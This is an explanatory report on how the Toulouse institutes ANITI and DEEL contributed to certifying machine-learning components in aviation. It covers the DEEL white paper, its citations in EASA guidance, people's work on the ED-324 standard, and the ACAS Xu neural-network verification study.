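# ANITI and DEEL in Toulouse: their influence on trustworthy and certifiable AI in Europe

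## What are ANITI and DEEL, and what did they promise?

The Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) is a French public AI research institute founded in 2019. DEEL, short for DEpendable and Explainable Learning, is a Franco-Quebec research project that started in 2018 and later became part of ANITI's programme. Both work on how to show that a system that relies on machine learning is safe enough to carry people. This problem is especially important in Toulouse, which is home to Airbus and much of France's aerospace research.

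Machine learning lets software learn a task from examples. A program trained on many thousands of pictures of runways can find the runway in a new picture, and engineers would like to use such programs to help pilots land or to spot obstacles in front of a train. An authority has to agree that such a program is safe before a passenger aircraft can use it. Authorities decide this using methods that date from a time when people wrote all software by hand.

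### How an authority certifies a system

Certification is an authority's decision, based on evidence, that a system meets the applicable safety rules. The slides of ANITI's *Theme 6* (2020) define it as the "evaluation of an argumentation". For example, a manufacturer argues that an aircraft is safe, and the authority judges that argument, which is not a mathematical proof.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), DEEL's white paper on certification, describes how this works for a large aeroplane. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and rate how bad the loss of each would be, on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. This rating helps to set a "development assurance level" from E to A. Level A, for functions whose failure could bring down the aircraft, requires the most evidence.

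The regulations set only high-level objectives. To meet them, a manufacturer usually follows an industry standard that the authorities already accept as a means of compliance, so the two sides do not have to agree each time on what counts as a good argument. For software that standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Under DO-178C, the developers write down what the software must do, refine those requirements until a programmer can code from them, and record the links from each piece of code to a requirement and from each requirement to its tests. An inspector can follow these links in either direction to find code that no requirement calls for and requirements that nobody tested.

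In rail, an independent assessor examines the safety case and reports on it, and an operator may defend a new system by comparing it with a similar one already in service. There is no certification for car equipment, although a new vehicle model needs approval as a whole. Manufacturers adopt ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics, voluntarily. Delseny and colleagues therefore use "certification" in a broad sense that need not involve an outside authority, so when people across these industries speak of "certifiable AI", they may not mean AI that such an authority would certify.

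### Why machine learning does not fit

Delseny and colleagues point to two basic differences between machine learning and ordinary software. Learning algorithms are stochastic, so their results depend partly on chance. Also, data rather than programmed instructions determine how the finished component behaves.

A neural network that looks for a runway in a camera image runs on short, simple code that multiplies numbers, adds them up and repeats. An engineer can trace each line to a requirement such as "compute this layer", and a single test image will exercise nearly all of the code. But no line can be traced to the requirement that matters, which is "find the runway". Whether the network does that depends on its weights, often millions of numbers set during training, and no weight corresponds to anything that anyone wrote down. The developers could trace every line of code to a requirement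 and still know almost nothing about how the network will behave in fog.

The requirement is also hard to write, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what a runway looks like in every light and weather. That is why engineers turned to machine learning. The training images then serve as the specification, so whether the software meets its specification depends partly on whether someone chose the right images. In 2020, ANITI listed the lack of formal specifications, and of formal properties to verify, among the main difficulties.

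This is why Delseny and colleagues warn that existing standards, even where they can apply, might miss the "actual intent of certification". Since 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration has worked on a possible alternative to the standards, a short set of properties that any certifiable product should have, whatever the technology. Its intended functions should be the right ones, the implementation should match them, and anything extra in it should do no unacceptable harm. Delseny and colleagues consider these properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance. Manufacturers would still need to know what evidence to provide for a neural network, and DEEL and ANITI set out to work that out.

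### Who runs, pays for and signs what

DEEL is older than ANITI and helped to create it. IRT Saint Exupéry, a technological research institute in Toulouse funded by the French state and the institute's industrial members, launched DEEL in 2018 with two partners from Quebec, the AI consortium IVADO and the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ. In February 2019 the institute signed an agreement with the federation of Toulouse's universities, and DEEL's industrial partners, including Airbus, Thales, Continental and Renault, joined the city's bid for a national AI institute, which became ANITI. An international jury chose the bid in April 2019 as one of four. According to IRT Saint Exupéry (2020), DEEL contributed strongly to the choice of Toulouse, and the president of the university federation agreed that it had played an important role. In December 2020 the partners moved DEEL into ANITI's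 programme on certifiable AI. Grégory Flandin of IRT Saint Exupéry then both directed DEEL and ran that programme's operations.

The federation of universities coordinates ANITI. Figures for its budget vary with what they count. The founding brochure, Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' *Artificial & Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute* (2019), targets 100 million euros over four years from all sources, including 24 million from the Occitanie region. IRT Saint Exupéry put the four-year budget at 80 million. In May 2024 the state renewed ANITI as an "AI cluster", with 19 research chairs and eight programmes. The press release, Université de Toulouse's *ANITI, pionnier dans l'IA de confiance, devient un cluster labellisé par l'État* (2024), gives a budget of 70 million and presents DEEL's way of working as the model for all eight programmes.

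At ANITI, a chair is a small research team around a senior scientist. The most relevant here is led by Claire Pagetti of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Her first chair worked on running neural networks safely on new processors and on verifying the behaviour of whole systems. She leads its successor, CertifEmbAI, with two engineers from Airbus, which ANITI names as the primary industrial partner. The first chair verified small networks, while CertifEmbAI works on computer vision for uses such as landing an aircraft by camera, where the networks are much larger and the specification is much harder to write.

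It is often unclear who should get credit for a result, as with the white paper. Its cover names DEEL's certification workgroup and IRT Saint Exupéry, and it lists 28 contributors. Sixteen worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the railway operator SNCF, six for the French defence procurement agency, four for IRT Saint Exupéry and two for ONERA. None listed ANITI or a university as an employer. The money came from the institute's members, the state's investment programme and a regional aerospace research network. The paper lists ANITI as one of the four bodies that operated DEEL. The workgroup finished the paper's first version in June 2020, six months before DEEL moved into ANITI.

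Even so, ANITI lists the white paper among the outputs of Pagetti's first chair. This is partly justified, since Pagetti and her co-chair Kevin Delmas are the two contributors from ONERA, and Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus also collaborated with the chair. But most of the people who wrote it were industrial and government engineers, who met for two days a month and, according to ANITI, gave about a fifth of their working time, so calling it "ANITI's white paper" would be misleading. It would also be misleading to call DEEL's software libraries ANITI's, because they came out of a project that IRT Saint Exupéry started and managed with its partners.

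For DEEL's first phase, from 2018 to 2023, IRT Saint Exupéry reports the following totals:

| Item | Reported total |
|---|---|
| Budget | 30 million euros |
| Partners | 27, of which 15 industrial |
| Publications | over 80, about 30% of them in top-ranked conferences or journals |
| Software libraries | 8, of which 6 open source |
| Deliveries to industrial partners | over 100 |

These numbers come from the project itself and measure what it produced, not whether anybody used it. The "deliveries" are particularly hard to assess because the institute does not describe them.

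A second phase began in January 2024 and should last four years. It continues the work on explaining models, bias in data, robustness and statistical guarantees, and extends the results to text and to text combined with images. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The white paper had left this out and covered only systems that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service.

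### The promises

The boldest statements came early. In February 2019, DEEL aimed to mature AI technologies enough for use on board aircraft, spacecraft and land vehicles, according to Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' *Séduits par le projet Aniti, les industriels s'engagent* (2019). Two years later, IRT Saint Exupéry's one-page presentation *DEpendable & Explainable Learning* (2021) promised industrial partners the tools and building blocks to "secure and certify the development of their critical systems", and to do so "in a short time".

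The institute now describes the project in similar but slightly weaker terms. It says the tools will let manufacturers "secure the development, within a short timeframe", and has dropped the word "certify" from the sentence, though certification is still the stated goal of the second phase. Certifying a product, unlike securing its development, requires an authority to agree, but it would probably be a mistake to read too much into an edit on a web page.

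ANITI's own founding goals were more modest. Université de Toulouse's description of the institute, *ANITI*, refers to methods, models and tools to "support the design and validation of critical autonomous systems". Pagetti's first chair aimed to contribute to the new aviation standards and propose concrete methods towards certification. By 2024, a press release from the university listed the definition of standards with the certification authorities among ANITI's results, along with methods that make it possible to certify the AI models in functions such as collision avoidance. The press release does not name a standard, an authority or a certified product.

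Put in a form that one can check, the goals come to this:

1. A partner obtains certification for a system with a machine-learning function, and methods from DEEL or ANITI form part of the evidence.
2. People from DEEL or ANITI help to write the standards that such a system will have to meet.
3. Regulators and engineers outside the project recognise its research and draw on it.
4. Industrial partners use its tools in their own development work.

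"A short time" has no date attached. The nearest thing to a deadline is the end of the original five-year project in 2023.

### What outsiders have said

Several outside bodies have looked at ANITI. None seems to have published a judgement on its work on certification.

ANITI was first assessed before it had done any work, when it received an A+ in the opening round of the national competition. This was the top mark in *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase*, a list from ANR, the French research funding agency. In 2022 an international jury reviewed the Côte d'Azur institute, one of the other three winners, at its halfway point. That institute announced a "very favourable" opinion and three million euros in extra funds. No comparable account for ANITI appears to be public.

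The selection of the AI clusters in 2023 and 2024 was more thorough. ANR's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster* describes a committee of 16, led by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Antoine Bordes, that questioned each team in person and graded its plans in nine areas, including research, training, governance and finance. Certification and standards were not among the criteria. The committee recommended ANITI for funding, which is a good sign about the institute as a whole, but the committee's reports went to the project leaders and ANR's account does not include them.

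Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review of the national AI strategy by France's court of auditors, credits the four institutes with giving French AI research some structure. It also finds that they did not really get going until 2021 and that four-year grants were too short. The concern about grant length seems fair for work on certification in particular, since standards take years to write. The auditors put the state's grant to the ANITI cluster at 20 million euros and private co-funding at 20%, the lowest share of the nine clusters and exactly the minimum that the call required. This is surprising for an institute that so strongly emphasizes its ties to industry. The low share may not mean much if companies contribute mainly by lending staff or through DEEL's separate budget, but the auditors do not address this. Their section on trustworthy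 AI discusses test facilities and France's new AI safety institute, but mentions neither ANITI nor DEEL. The funding agency planned to measure the clusters' first results in 2026.

### What counts as influence

Without an independent assessment of their influence, this report counts three kinds of evidence: a regulator or company that cites the work by name, a named person from DEEL or ANITI who helped to write a standard, and a documented user of the software. A resemblance between two texts does not count, because anyone who started from DO-178C and asked where a neural network fails to fit would come up with a similar list of problems, whether or not they had read anything from Toulouse. Delseny and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that theirs was "definitely not the only initiative" on trust and machine learning, and some of them sat on other committees working on the same questions.

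The test is strict and will miss some influence. ANITI's slides from 2020 mention "regular discussion with EASA", the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Those discussions could plausibly have changed officials' thinking without being cited anywhere, but the extent of that influence is impossible to determine without a record of what the two sides discussed.

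## How far did the white paper enter EASA and industry guidance?

EASA cites the white paper in its guidance on machine learning, but the documented influence is narrow. EASA uses the paper for one definition, for a list of sampling methods and as an example of good practice on data quality. The framework around those details seems to draw more on EASA's own studies with Daedalean, a Swiss AI start-up.

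### What the white paper contains

The white paper is 113 pages long and has 28 contributors from eleven organisations. Sixteen of them worked for companies: three each for Airbus and Thales, two each for Apsys, Continental, Safran and SNCF, and one each for Renault and Scalian.

Delseny and colleagues asked what properties a system that uses machine learning should have before it is certified. They listed eight "high-level properties" that they considered necessary but not sufficient: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. A year later, the workgroup's slides in Pagetti (2022) added repeatability, provability and monitorability, bringing the total to eleven.

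The workgroup then looked for whatever makes these properties hard to demonstrate. It went through a typical development process step by step, asking where an engineer's choice could introduce a fault. Setting all of a network's initial weights to zero, for example, is a well-known mistake. The workgroup wanted to trace each fault to its effect on the safety of the whole system, but this proved intractable because training is so opaque, so it traced faults only as far as the high-level properties.

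It also examined technologies that resemble machine learning and that authorities already accept. Authorities allow complex off-the-shelf processors in aircraft, although these are also partly black boxes, because they have a long record of widespread use and a precisely defined set of instructions. A neural network built for one task on one aircraft has neither. Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, depend on data much as neural networks do, but confidence in them comes from a detailed standard for that one function. Copying this approach would mean writing a new standard for every function that uses machine learning.

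Finally, the workgroup looked for techniques that already have convenient properties. A decision tree's output is explainable because an engineer can follow each decision from the root to the leaf. For neural networks, a method called Reluplex can prove mathematically that a network obeys a given rule. Researchers had used it to show, for instance, that a collision-avoidance network for drones never gives a strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. However, that network was of moderate size, with eight layers of 300 nodes, and Reluplex can only check rules expressible as linear combinations of variables.

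This work produced the paper's seven main challenges:

| Challenge | What is difficult |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | Turning an error rate on a dataset into a failure rate in operation |
| Resilience | Keeping the system safe when the learned component fails |
| Specifiability | Writing down completely what the component should do |
| Data quality and representativeness | Showing that the data are sound and resemble real conditions |
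| Explainability | Making the component's behaviour understandable to people |
| Robustness | Coping with abnormal inputs, and treating similar inputs alike |
| Verifiability | Checking that the component meets its requirements |

The chapters on these challenges mostly lead to further questions. Delseny and colleagues call the paper a "snapshot of a work that is still in progress", and the chapter on resilience, for instance, ends with the question of how to detect inputs that the model was not trained for. This probably limited how much EASA could take from the paper, because a manufacturer cannot use a list of open questions as a means of compliance, even if the authority agrees with it.

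### From errors per image to failures per hour

The white paper's chapter on probabilistic assessment deals with a difference in how engineers measure failure. Safety engineers count failures per hour, while machine-learning engineers count errors per image. For a large transport aircraft, the loss of a function as critical as flight control must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Converting errors per image into failures per hour requires an estimate of how many things the system will need to recognise in an hour.

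Delseny and colleagues use the example of a car that detects pedestrians and other obstacles and gets one in a thousand wrong. In a city, they assume, it meets one obstacle a minute:

60 obstacles per hour × 0.001 = 0.06 failures per hour

That is a failure about every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same car fails once every 1,000 hours. The network and its test score are the same in both places, but the risk differs by a factor of 60.

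The score also does not show what kind of error the network makes. Missing a pedestrian could be catastrophic, while braking for one who is not there is less serious, but training usually penalises both errors equally. Delseny and colleagues discuss a proposal to weight each error by the harm it would do. They point out that this does not quite match aviation's definition of risk, which combines an event's severity with its frequency.

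A harder problem is whether the figure of one in a thousand will hold on real roads. Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee of this form: with probability at least 1 − ε, the error in operation is no more than the error in training plus a gap δ, where

δ ≤ C₁√(VC/N) + C₂√(log(1/ε)/N)

Here N is the number of training examples, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and VC measures how flexible the model is. A more flexible model can fit its training examples by memorising them, so it needs more examples before its training score is a good guide to how it will perform on new data.

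Delseny and colleagues use values typical of deep learning. With a VC dimension of 100,000 and a target gap of 0.00001, N has to be around 10¹⁵. Collecting that many images at one per second would take over 30 million years. They conclude that the approach is "theoretically correct but practically intractable", and that nobody yet had a way to link error rates on a dataset to error rates in the world.

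### Where EASA cites the paper

EASA has published its guidance as two concept papers. Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, came out in December 2021, nine months after the white paper, and covers systems that assist a human. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in 2024 and adds systems that work in a team with a human.

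Issue 01 cites the white paper at least twice, both times on page 39, in the part on managing data. Issue 02 keeps both citations, on pages 57 and 60, and adds at least one more in its glossary, on page 248. It also lists the paper among its references.

The most interesting citation concerns data quality. EASA lists what a manufacturer should specify about its data, such as accuracy, origin and relevance to the intended use. It then says that this guidance will need refining as industry standards progress and in light of "other best practices", and gives the white paper as its example. Being mentioned alongside WG-114/G-34, the joint committee that writes aviation standards for AI, is real recognition. But EASA cites the paper only as a possible source of future refinements, and names an existing aviation data standard, ED-76A, as the starting point for the list itself. The sentence citing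 the paper remained almost unchanged in 2024.

The citation on sampling matters less, because it covers standard statistical methods for which EASA could have cited a textbook. EASA lists five ways to draw a sample from a larger body of data (simple random, clustered, stratified, systematic and multiphase) and refers to the white paper for them.

The glossary entry is for "resilience", which EASA defines almost word for word as Delseny and colleagues do: the ability of a system to keep operating when an error or fault has occurred. The idea did not originate in Toulouse. Delseny and colleagues use the word as a synonym for fault tolerance, and say that specialists in dependable systems usually mean something slightly more specific, that people can still justifiably trust the service when conditions change. The definition has some practical effect, because EASA gives resilience as an example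 of the safety requirements a manufacturer should write down for a machine-learning component, but the manufacturer's obligations would hardly change if EASA had taken the definition from somewhere else.

### Whether the paper shaped EASA's framework

A stronger claim would be that the white paper shaped EASA's framework itself. That framework centres on learning assurance, EASA's name for the planned activities that give confidence in a system trained on data, which it arranges in a "W-shaped process".

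Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, working down the left side from requirements to implementation and back up the right side through testing. A trained model needs to go through something like this twice, which turns the V into a W. Developers first prepare the data, then train and verify the model. Next, they convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, since the conversion may have changed its behaviour. Finally, they check that their data and verification covered the conditions in which the system will operate.

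The dates do not support the white paper as the source. EASA and Daedalean published their first joint study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, in 2020, and Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported that the study defined a "learning assurance" framework. DEEL's workgroup finished the first version of the white paper in June 2020 and released an improved version in March 2021. By then EASA was well into drafting Issue 01. When EASA released it, the agency said the document had matured over the previous year and a half, which puts the start around mid-2020.

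EASA opened a draft for public consultation in April 2021. Aviation Today (2021) quoted its central passage, in which EASA proposes learning assurance and says the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on unseen data. The passage appears nearly word for word in the December 2021 version, so the core of the framework was in place within weeks of the white paper's release and barely changed over the rest of the year.

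The two documents also differ in ways that would be odd if one were the model for the other:

- Delseny and colleagues describe development as a list of ten steps and deliberately leave out loops. EASA stresses that the process is highly iterative.
- The white paper does not cover how engineers implement a trained model in software and hardware. EASA devotes a whole arm of the W to it.
- Delseny and colleagues use "robustness" both for coping with abnormal inputs and for giving similar answers to similar inputs. EASA calls the latter "stability" and defines it separately.
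- Delseny and colleagues leave open whether authorities should certify a process or a set of properties. EASA organises learning assurance by steps in a process.

EASA's citations point the same way. Besides the three uses of the white paper, Issue 02 cites the Daedalean studies on at least six pages:

| Subject in Issue 02 | Work that EASA credits |
|---|---|
| Good practice on data quality | White paper |
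| Sampling methods | White paper |
| Definition of resilience | White paper |
| Checking that data are representative | Daedalean study, 2020 |
| Limits on the gap between training and operation (two pages) | Daedalean study, 2020 |
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Daedalean study, 2020 |
| Methods for explaining a model | Daedalean study, 2021 |
| Definition of generalisation capability | Daedalean study, 2020 |

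Issue 02 also has a worked example of about 14 pages on a camera-based landing guidance system. The example comes from EASA's work with Daedalean.

The entry on training and operation concerns the same problem as the pedestrian example, which is the white paper's first main challenge. EASA asks manufacturers for a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. It discusses the same family of formulas as Delseny and colleagues and concludes that, for large neural networks, the limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA credits this conclusion to the Daedalean study. In the meantime, it suggests deriving a limit from a large separate test set.

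The count makes it hard to argue that the white paper was EASA's main source, but it doesn't show which work was better. EASA co-wrote the Daedalean studies, and agencies tend to cite their own work. The studies also offered methods for a particular kind of system, and such methods are easier to put into guidance than a survey of difficulties.

The best evidence for a deeper influence is in the white paper's acknowledgements, which list Guillaume Soudain of EASA among the 16 reviewers of the second version. Soudain is also the named author of both concept papers. He therefore read the white paper closely, probably before the public draft of Issue 01 appeared, and very likely learned something from it. However, he was there to comment on the paper, so ideas may equally have passed from EASA to Toulouse, and it is unclear which way the influence mostly ran. The white paper already refers to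 EASA's "building blocks" for trustworthy AI and borrows its idea that more effort at one stage can make up for less at another.

### From guidance to rules

The concept papers are not binding. EASA describes Issue 02 as a basis for formal rulemaking, and in November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, with a second planned for 2026. It has not been shown that the white paper influenced these rules. The definition of resilience is the most likely part to carry over, since references to best practice or sampling methods fit better in guidance than in a rule. Even then, the regulation might not cite the source of the definition, which is too generic for its wording alone to be strong evidence of where it came from.

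EASA is also waiting for results from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine-learning applications, which it commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In Issue 02, EASA relies on MLEAP's interim report for ways to measure whether a dataset is complete and representative. The white paper's fourth challenge covers the same subject, but EASA took specific methods from MLEAP and Daedalean instead. Arnault Ioualalen of Numalis was an invited speaker at the DEEL workgroup, so the two groups knew each other's work to some extent, but this doesn't show that MLEAP drew on the white paper.

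### Industry, rail and cars

The clearest lead in industry is a Thales document from September 2022, titled "ODDandHighLevelProperties", which EASA includes in the reference list of Issue 02. ODD stands for operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a component should work. "High-level properties" is the white paper's term for its central idea, and three of the paper's contributors worked for Thales. They may plausibly have taken the term back to the company, from where it reached EASA again. But the words are ordinary enough that the title does not prove this, and Thales continuing work that its own engineers began would be weaker evidence of influence than adoption by a company that had no part in the paper.

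The white paper was meant for trains and cars as well as aircraft, but the citations in EASA's guidance don't show whether it influenced those sectors. In 2021 there was little railway guidance on AI for it to influence. Delseny and colleagues reported that the main European standard for railway software, EN 50128, did not recommend AI above the lowest safety level, and that no specific work on certifying AI was under way at French or European level. The car industry was further ahead. Its document on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO PAS 21448, already dealt with cases where nothing breaks but the system misjudges the situation, including systems that use machine learning. Some members of the DEEL workgroup were also involved in that project, and the white paper draws on it. The car industry's work therefore influenced the white paper, but the reverse has not been shown.

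The same is true of the standards that will support the EU AI Act. EASA lists the European committee that writes them, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, among the groups whose progress it follows, but this does not connect the committee to the white paper.

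## What did DEEL and ANITI people contribute to aviation standards?

People from DEEL and ANITI are helping to write the standard that manufacturers will probably follow to certify machine learning in aircraft. Two contributors to the white paper were working on the standard by 2021, and the team under Claire Pagetti's ANITI chair says it has contributed to the section on implementation. It is hard to judge how much of the text they wrote, because the committee has hundreds of engineers and has not yet published the standard.

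### What the committee is writing

WG-114/G-34 is a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. It started in June 2019 and had more than 500 members by 2021, including engineers from Airbus, Boeing and Thales and officials from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, the committee wants authorities to recognise its standard as a means of compliance, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software.

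The committee has published two reports so far. The first, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE calls ER-022, is a "statement of concerns". The committee reviewed existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware for compatibility with machine learning, and concluded that they are not sufficient on their own, for much the same reasons the white paper gives. The white paper and AIR6988 came out within weeks of each other, in March and April 2021, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence in either direction. The second report, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), or ER-027, is a 25-page taxonomy of AI techniques and contains no guidance or objectives.

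The standard itself is ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. It treats a trained model and the processing of its data as one unit, a "machine learning constituent". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe what the draft expects developers to do:

1. Write the requirements for this unit and define its architecture.
2. Collect the data, check their quality and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
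3. Design and train the model.
4. Check that the requirements are right, and that the datasets and the model meet them.
5. Show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did after training.

The existing software and hardware standards still apply to the finished code and electronics.

The first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only development assurance level C and below, according to the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Manufacturers therefore could not use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a second edition.

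It is also late. In 2021 the committee hoped to publish by mid-2023. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The target then moved to the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, due on 31 December 2026, and there seems to have been no announcement since. The exact day is probably unreliable, because the same page dates the statement of concerns to 31 December 2020, four months before SAE issued it.

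The delay matters because EASA wants the standard in time for its own rules on AI, and its first regulatory proposal already refers to the draft. The FAA's concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The white paper had left much the same question open.

### Who worked on both

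ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from Pagetti's first chair, lists an "active contribution" to ED-324, "more particularly on the implementation section". This is ANITI's own account and doesn't say which of the chair's members did the work, but it is believable because the chair had relevant expertise. Its ACETONE tool turns a trained network into C code simple enough for engineers to calculate the longest time it could take to run. For one small network, this limit was about 6 million processor cycles, compared with 37 million for code from another generator, Keras2C. The Keras2C limit was higher because the code's structure forced the analysis to assume that every layer might be the slowest one. This kind of evidence is important for networks that run on aircraft, because a pilot cannot wait for a late answer.

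Christophe Gabreau of Airbus is the clearest link between the two groups. He is the second author of the white paper and the first of four authors of a 2021 position paper on the planned standard. EUROCAE's video series about the committee's work, *AI in Aviation* (2025), featured him among its experts. He also supervises a doctoral thesis at ANITI with Pagetti and others. Baptiste Lefevre of Thales also contributed to both papers, but the evidence for his committee work dates from 2021.

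The overlap is otherwise small. The position paper's other two authors, both from Thales, did not contribute to the white paper. Neither did any of the ten engineers whom the position paper thanks for defining the development process, even though one of them worked in Toulouse, at the civil aviation university ENAC. The committee's current leaders are not listed as contributors to the white paper either. They are the two chairs, Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales, a secretary from Simmonds Precision Products, and a document editor from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute.

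It is tempting to say that DEEL's people "moved into standards work", but the dates do not support this. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, puts the workgroup's first meeting in April 2019, only two months before the committee started. Those who worked on both seem to have done so at the same time:

| Person | Employer | DEEL or ANITI | Committee | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
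| Claire Pagetti | ONERA | Workgroup by 2020, then both chairs | Her chair contributed by 2023 | Worked on both at once; starting date on the committee unclear |
| Christophe Gabreau | Airbus | Workgroup by 2020 | By 2021, still involved in 2025 | Worked on both at once; Airbus would probably have sent someone anyway |
| Baptiste Lefevre | Thales | Workgroup by 2020 | By 2021 | Worked on both at once; Thales would probably have sent someone anyway |
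| Adrien Gauffriau | Airbus | Workgroup by 2020, co-leads the second chair | Possibly | Personal role not shown |
| Kevin Delmas | ONERA | Workgroup by 2020, co-chair | Possibly | Personal role not shown |

The last two entries are uncertain because ANITI says "several members" of the second chair take part in the committee but does not name them.

Airbus and Thales each supply one of the committee's chairs and have a commercial interest in the standard, so they would surely have sent engineers without DEEL. But DEEL may have changed how much those engineers knew. Pagetti counts 48 sessions in which certification specialists from different industries and AI experts taught each other their subjects. Someone who had attended them would plausibly have been more useful on the committee, but this can't be measured. The case for ANITI's influence is stronger with Pagetti, because ONERA is a research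 laboratory with no airliner to certify, and her ANITI chair gave her a team to work on the problem.

### Did the committee use the white paper?

The white paper had at least some influence on the future standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the standard "considered insights" from the white paper and two other documents when introducing its basic concepts. The other two are AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Emanuele Bezzecchi of Leonardo helped define the committee's development process, and Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace is also a member, so they should be well informed about the standard.

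However, it is unclear what the committee took from the white paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues list four basic concepts: the W-shaped process, the machine learning constituent, the development lifecycle and learning assurance. They note that three of these match EASA's guidance or terminology. The exception is the lifecycle, the sequence of steps for building a model. The 2021 position paper listed the white paper among seven earlier attempts to define a lifecycle. It found that none fitted fully into aviation's existing standards and that most lacked the detail needed for certification. Two of the white paper's contributors put their names to this judgement. They may have seen the white paper as a first step, since it did not cover how to implement a trained model.

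The lists of problems match more closely. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, by Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, repeats five challenges that the position paper set for the standard: specifying and verifying a black box, getting representative data, robustness, explainability, and safe fallback when something goes wrong. The white paper's seven challenges cover all five. Such a resemblance would normally be weak evidence of influence, but Gabreau and Lefevre helped write both lists, so some of the thinking very likely carried over. However, the position paper presents the challenges as part of EASA's approach to trustworthy AI, and anyone working on the subject in 2021 would have recognised them.

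### The ACAS Xu study

DEEL's workgroup also tested its ideas on ACAS Xu, a real system that helps drones avoid collisions. It takes in the distance and direction of another aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft and the time left before they reach the same height, and gives one of five answers: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original version looks up the answer in about 4 gigabytes of tables. Researchers at Stanford had proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks, which would need about 3 megabytes.

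The workgroup asked whether it could build a convincing case for certifying such a system. It chose ACAS Xu because it is about the easiest example. The tables already contain the right answer for every situation, so engineers have a complete specification to check the networks against. They have no such specification for a network that detects a runway in a camera image.

Since the networks do not always reproduce the tables, the workgroup designed a "hybrid architecture" that uses the networks where they copy the tables well and a backup where they do not. It is difficult to find out where the networks copy the tables well, because there are far too many possible situations to test one by one.

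The workgroup therefore divided the situations into boxes, each covering a small range of distances, angles and speeds. For each box, a program calculates every answer the network could give and checks that the table also gives that answer somewhere in the box:

answers of the network in the box ⊆ answers of the table in the box

Suppose the table lists "clear of conflict" for one part of a box and "weak left" for the rest. The network passes if it can output only those two answers within the box, and fails if it might output another, such as "strong right", anywhere in it.

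ANITI gives results for four sets of networks. The smaller test kept both speeds fixed and had 304,000 boxes. The larger test also varied the speeds, which produced more than 36 million boxes.

| Networks | Smaller test: time | Smaller test: boxes proved | Larger test: time | Larger test: boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 5 days | 84% | Over a year | No result |
| Adversarial | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
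| "Corner" | 32 hours | 90% | Over a month | No result |
| Built with DEEL's deel-lip library | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The way engineers train a network greatly affects how easily they can verify it. In the larger test, the deel-lip networks, whose output can change only as fast as their input, took about a tenth as long to verify as the adversarially trained ones, with almost the same success rate.

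But about 7% of the boxes, or some 2.6 million, still had no proof. The network may still be right in some of them, because some of these programs overestimate the range of answers a network could give. The backup would still have to cover them all, and it needs memory too. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, which comes to about 13,000 numbers. At four bytes each, the numbers for all 45 networks would take up about 2.4 megabytes, so the figure of 3 megabytes probably leaves out the backup. The real saving would then be smaller, though perhaps still large.

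The workgroup combined these results in an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. For ACAS Xu, the argument would run roughly as follows. The new system is acceptable if it gives the same advice as the tables. The networks do so wherever this has been proved, and the backup does so everywhere else. Engineers then have to show, through tests and timing analysis, that the code on the drone behaves like the networks they checked. The argument assumes that the tables are safe, which the proofs do not address.

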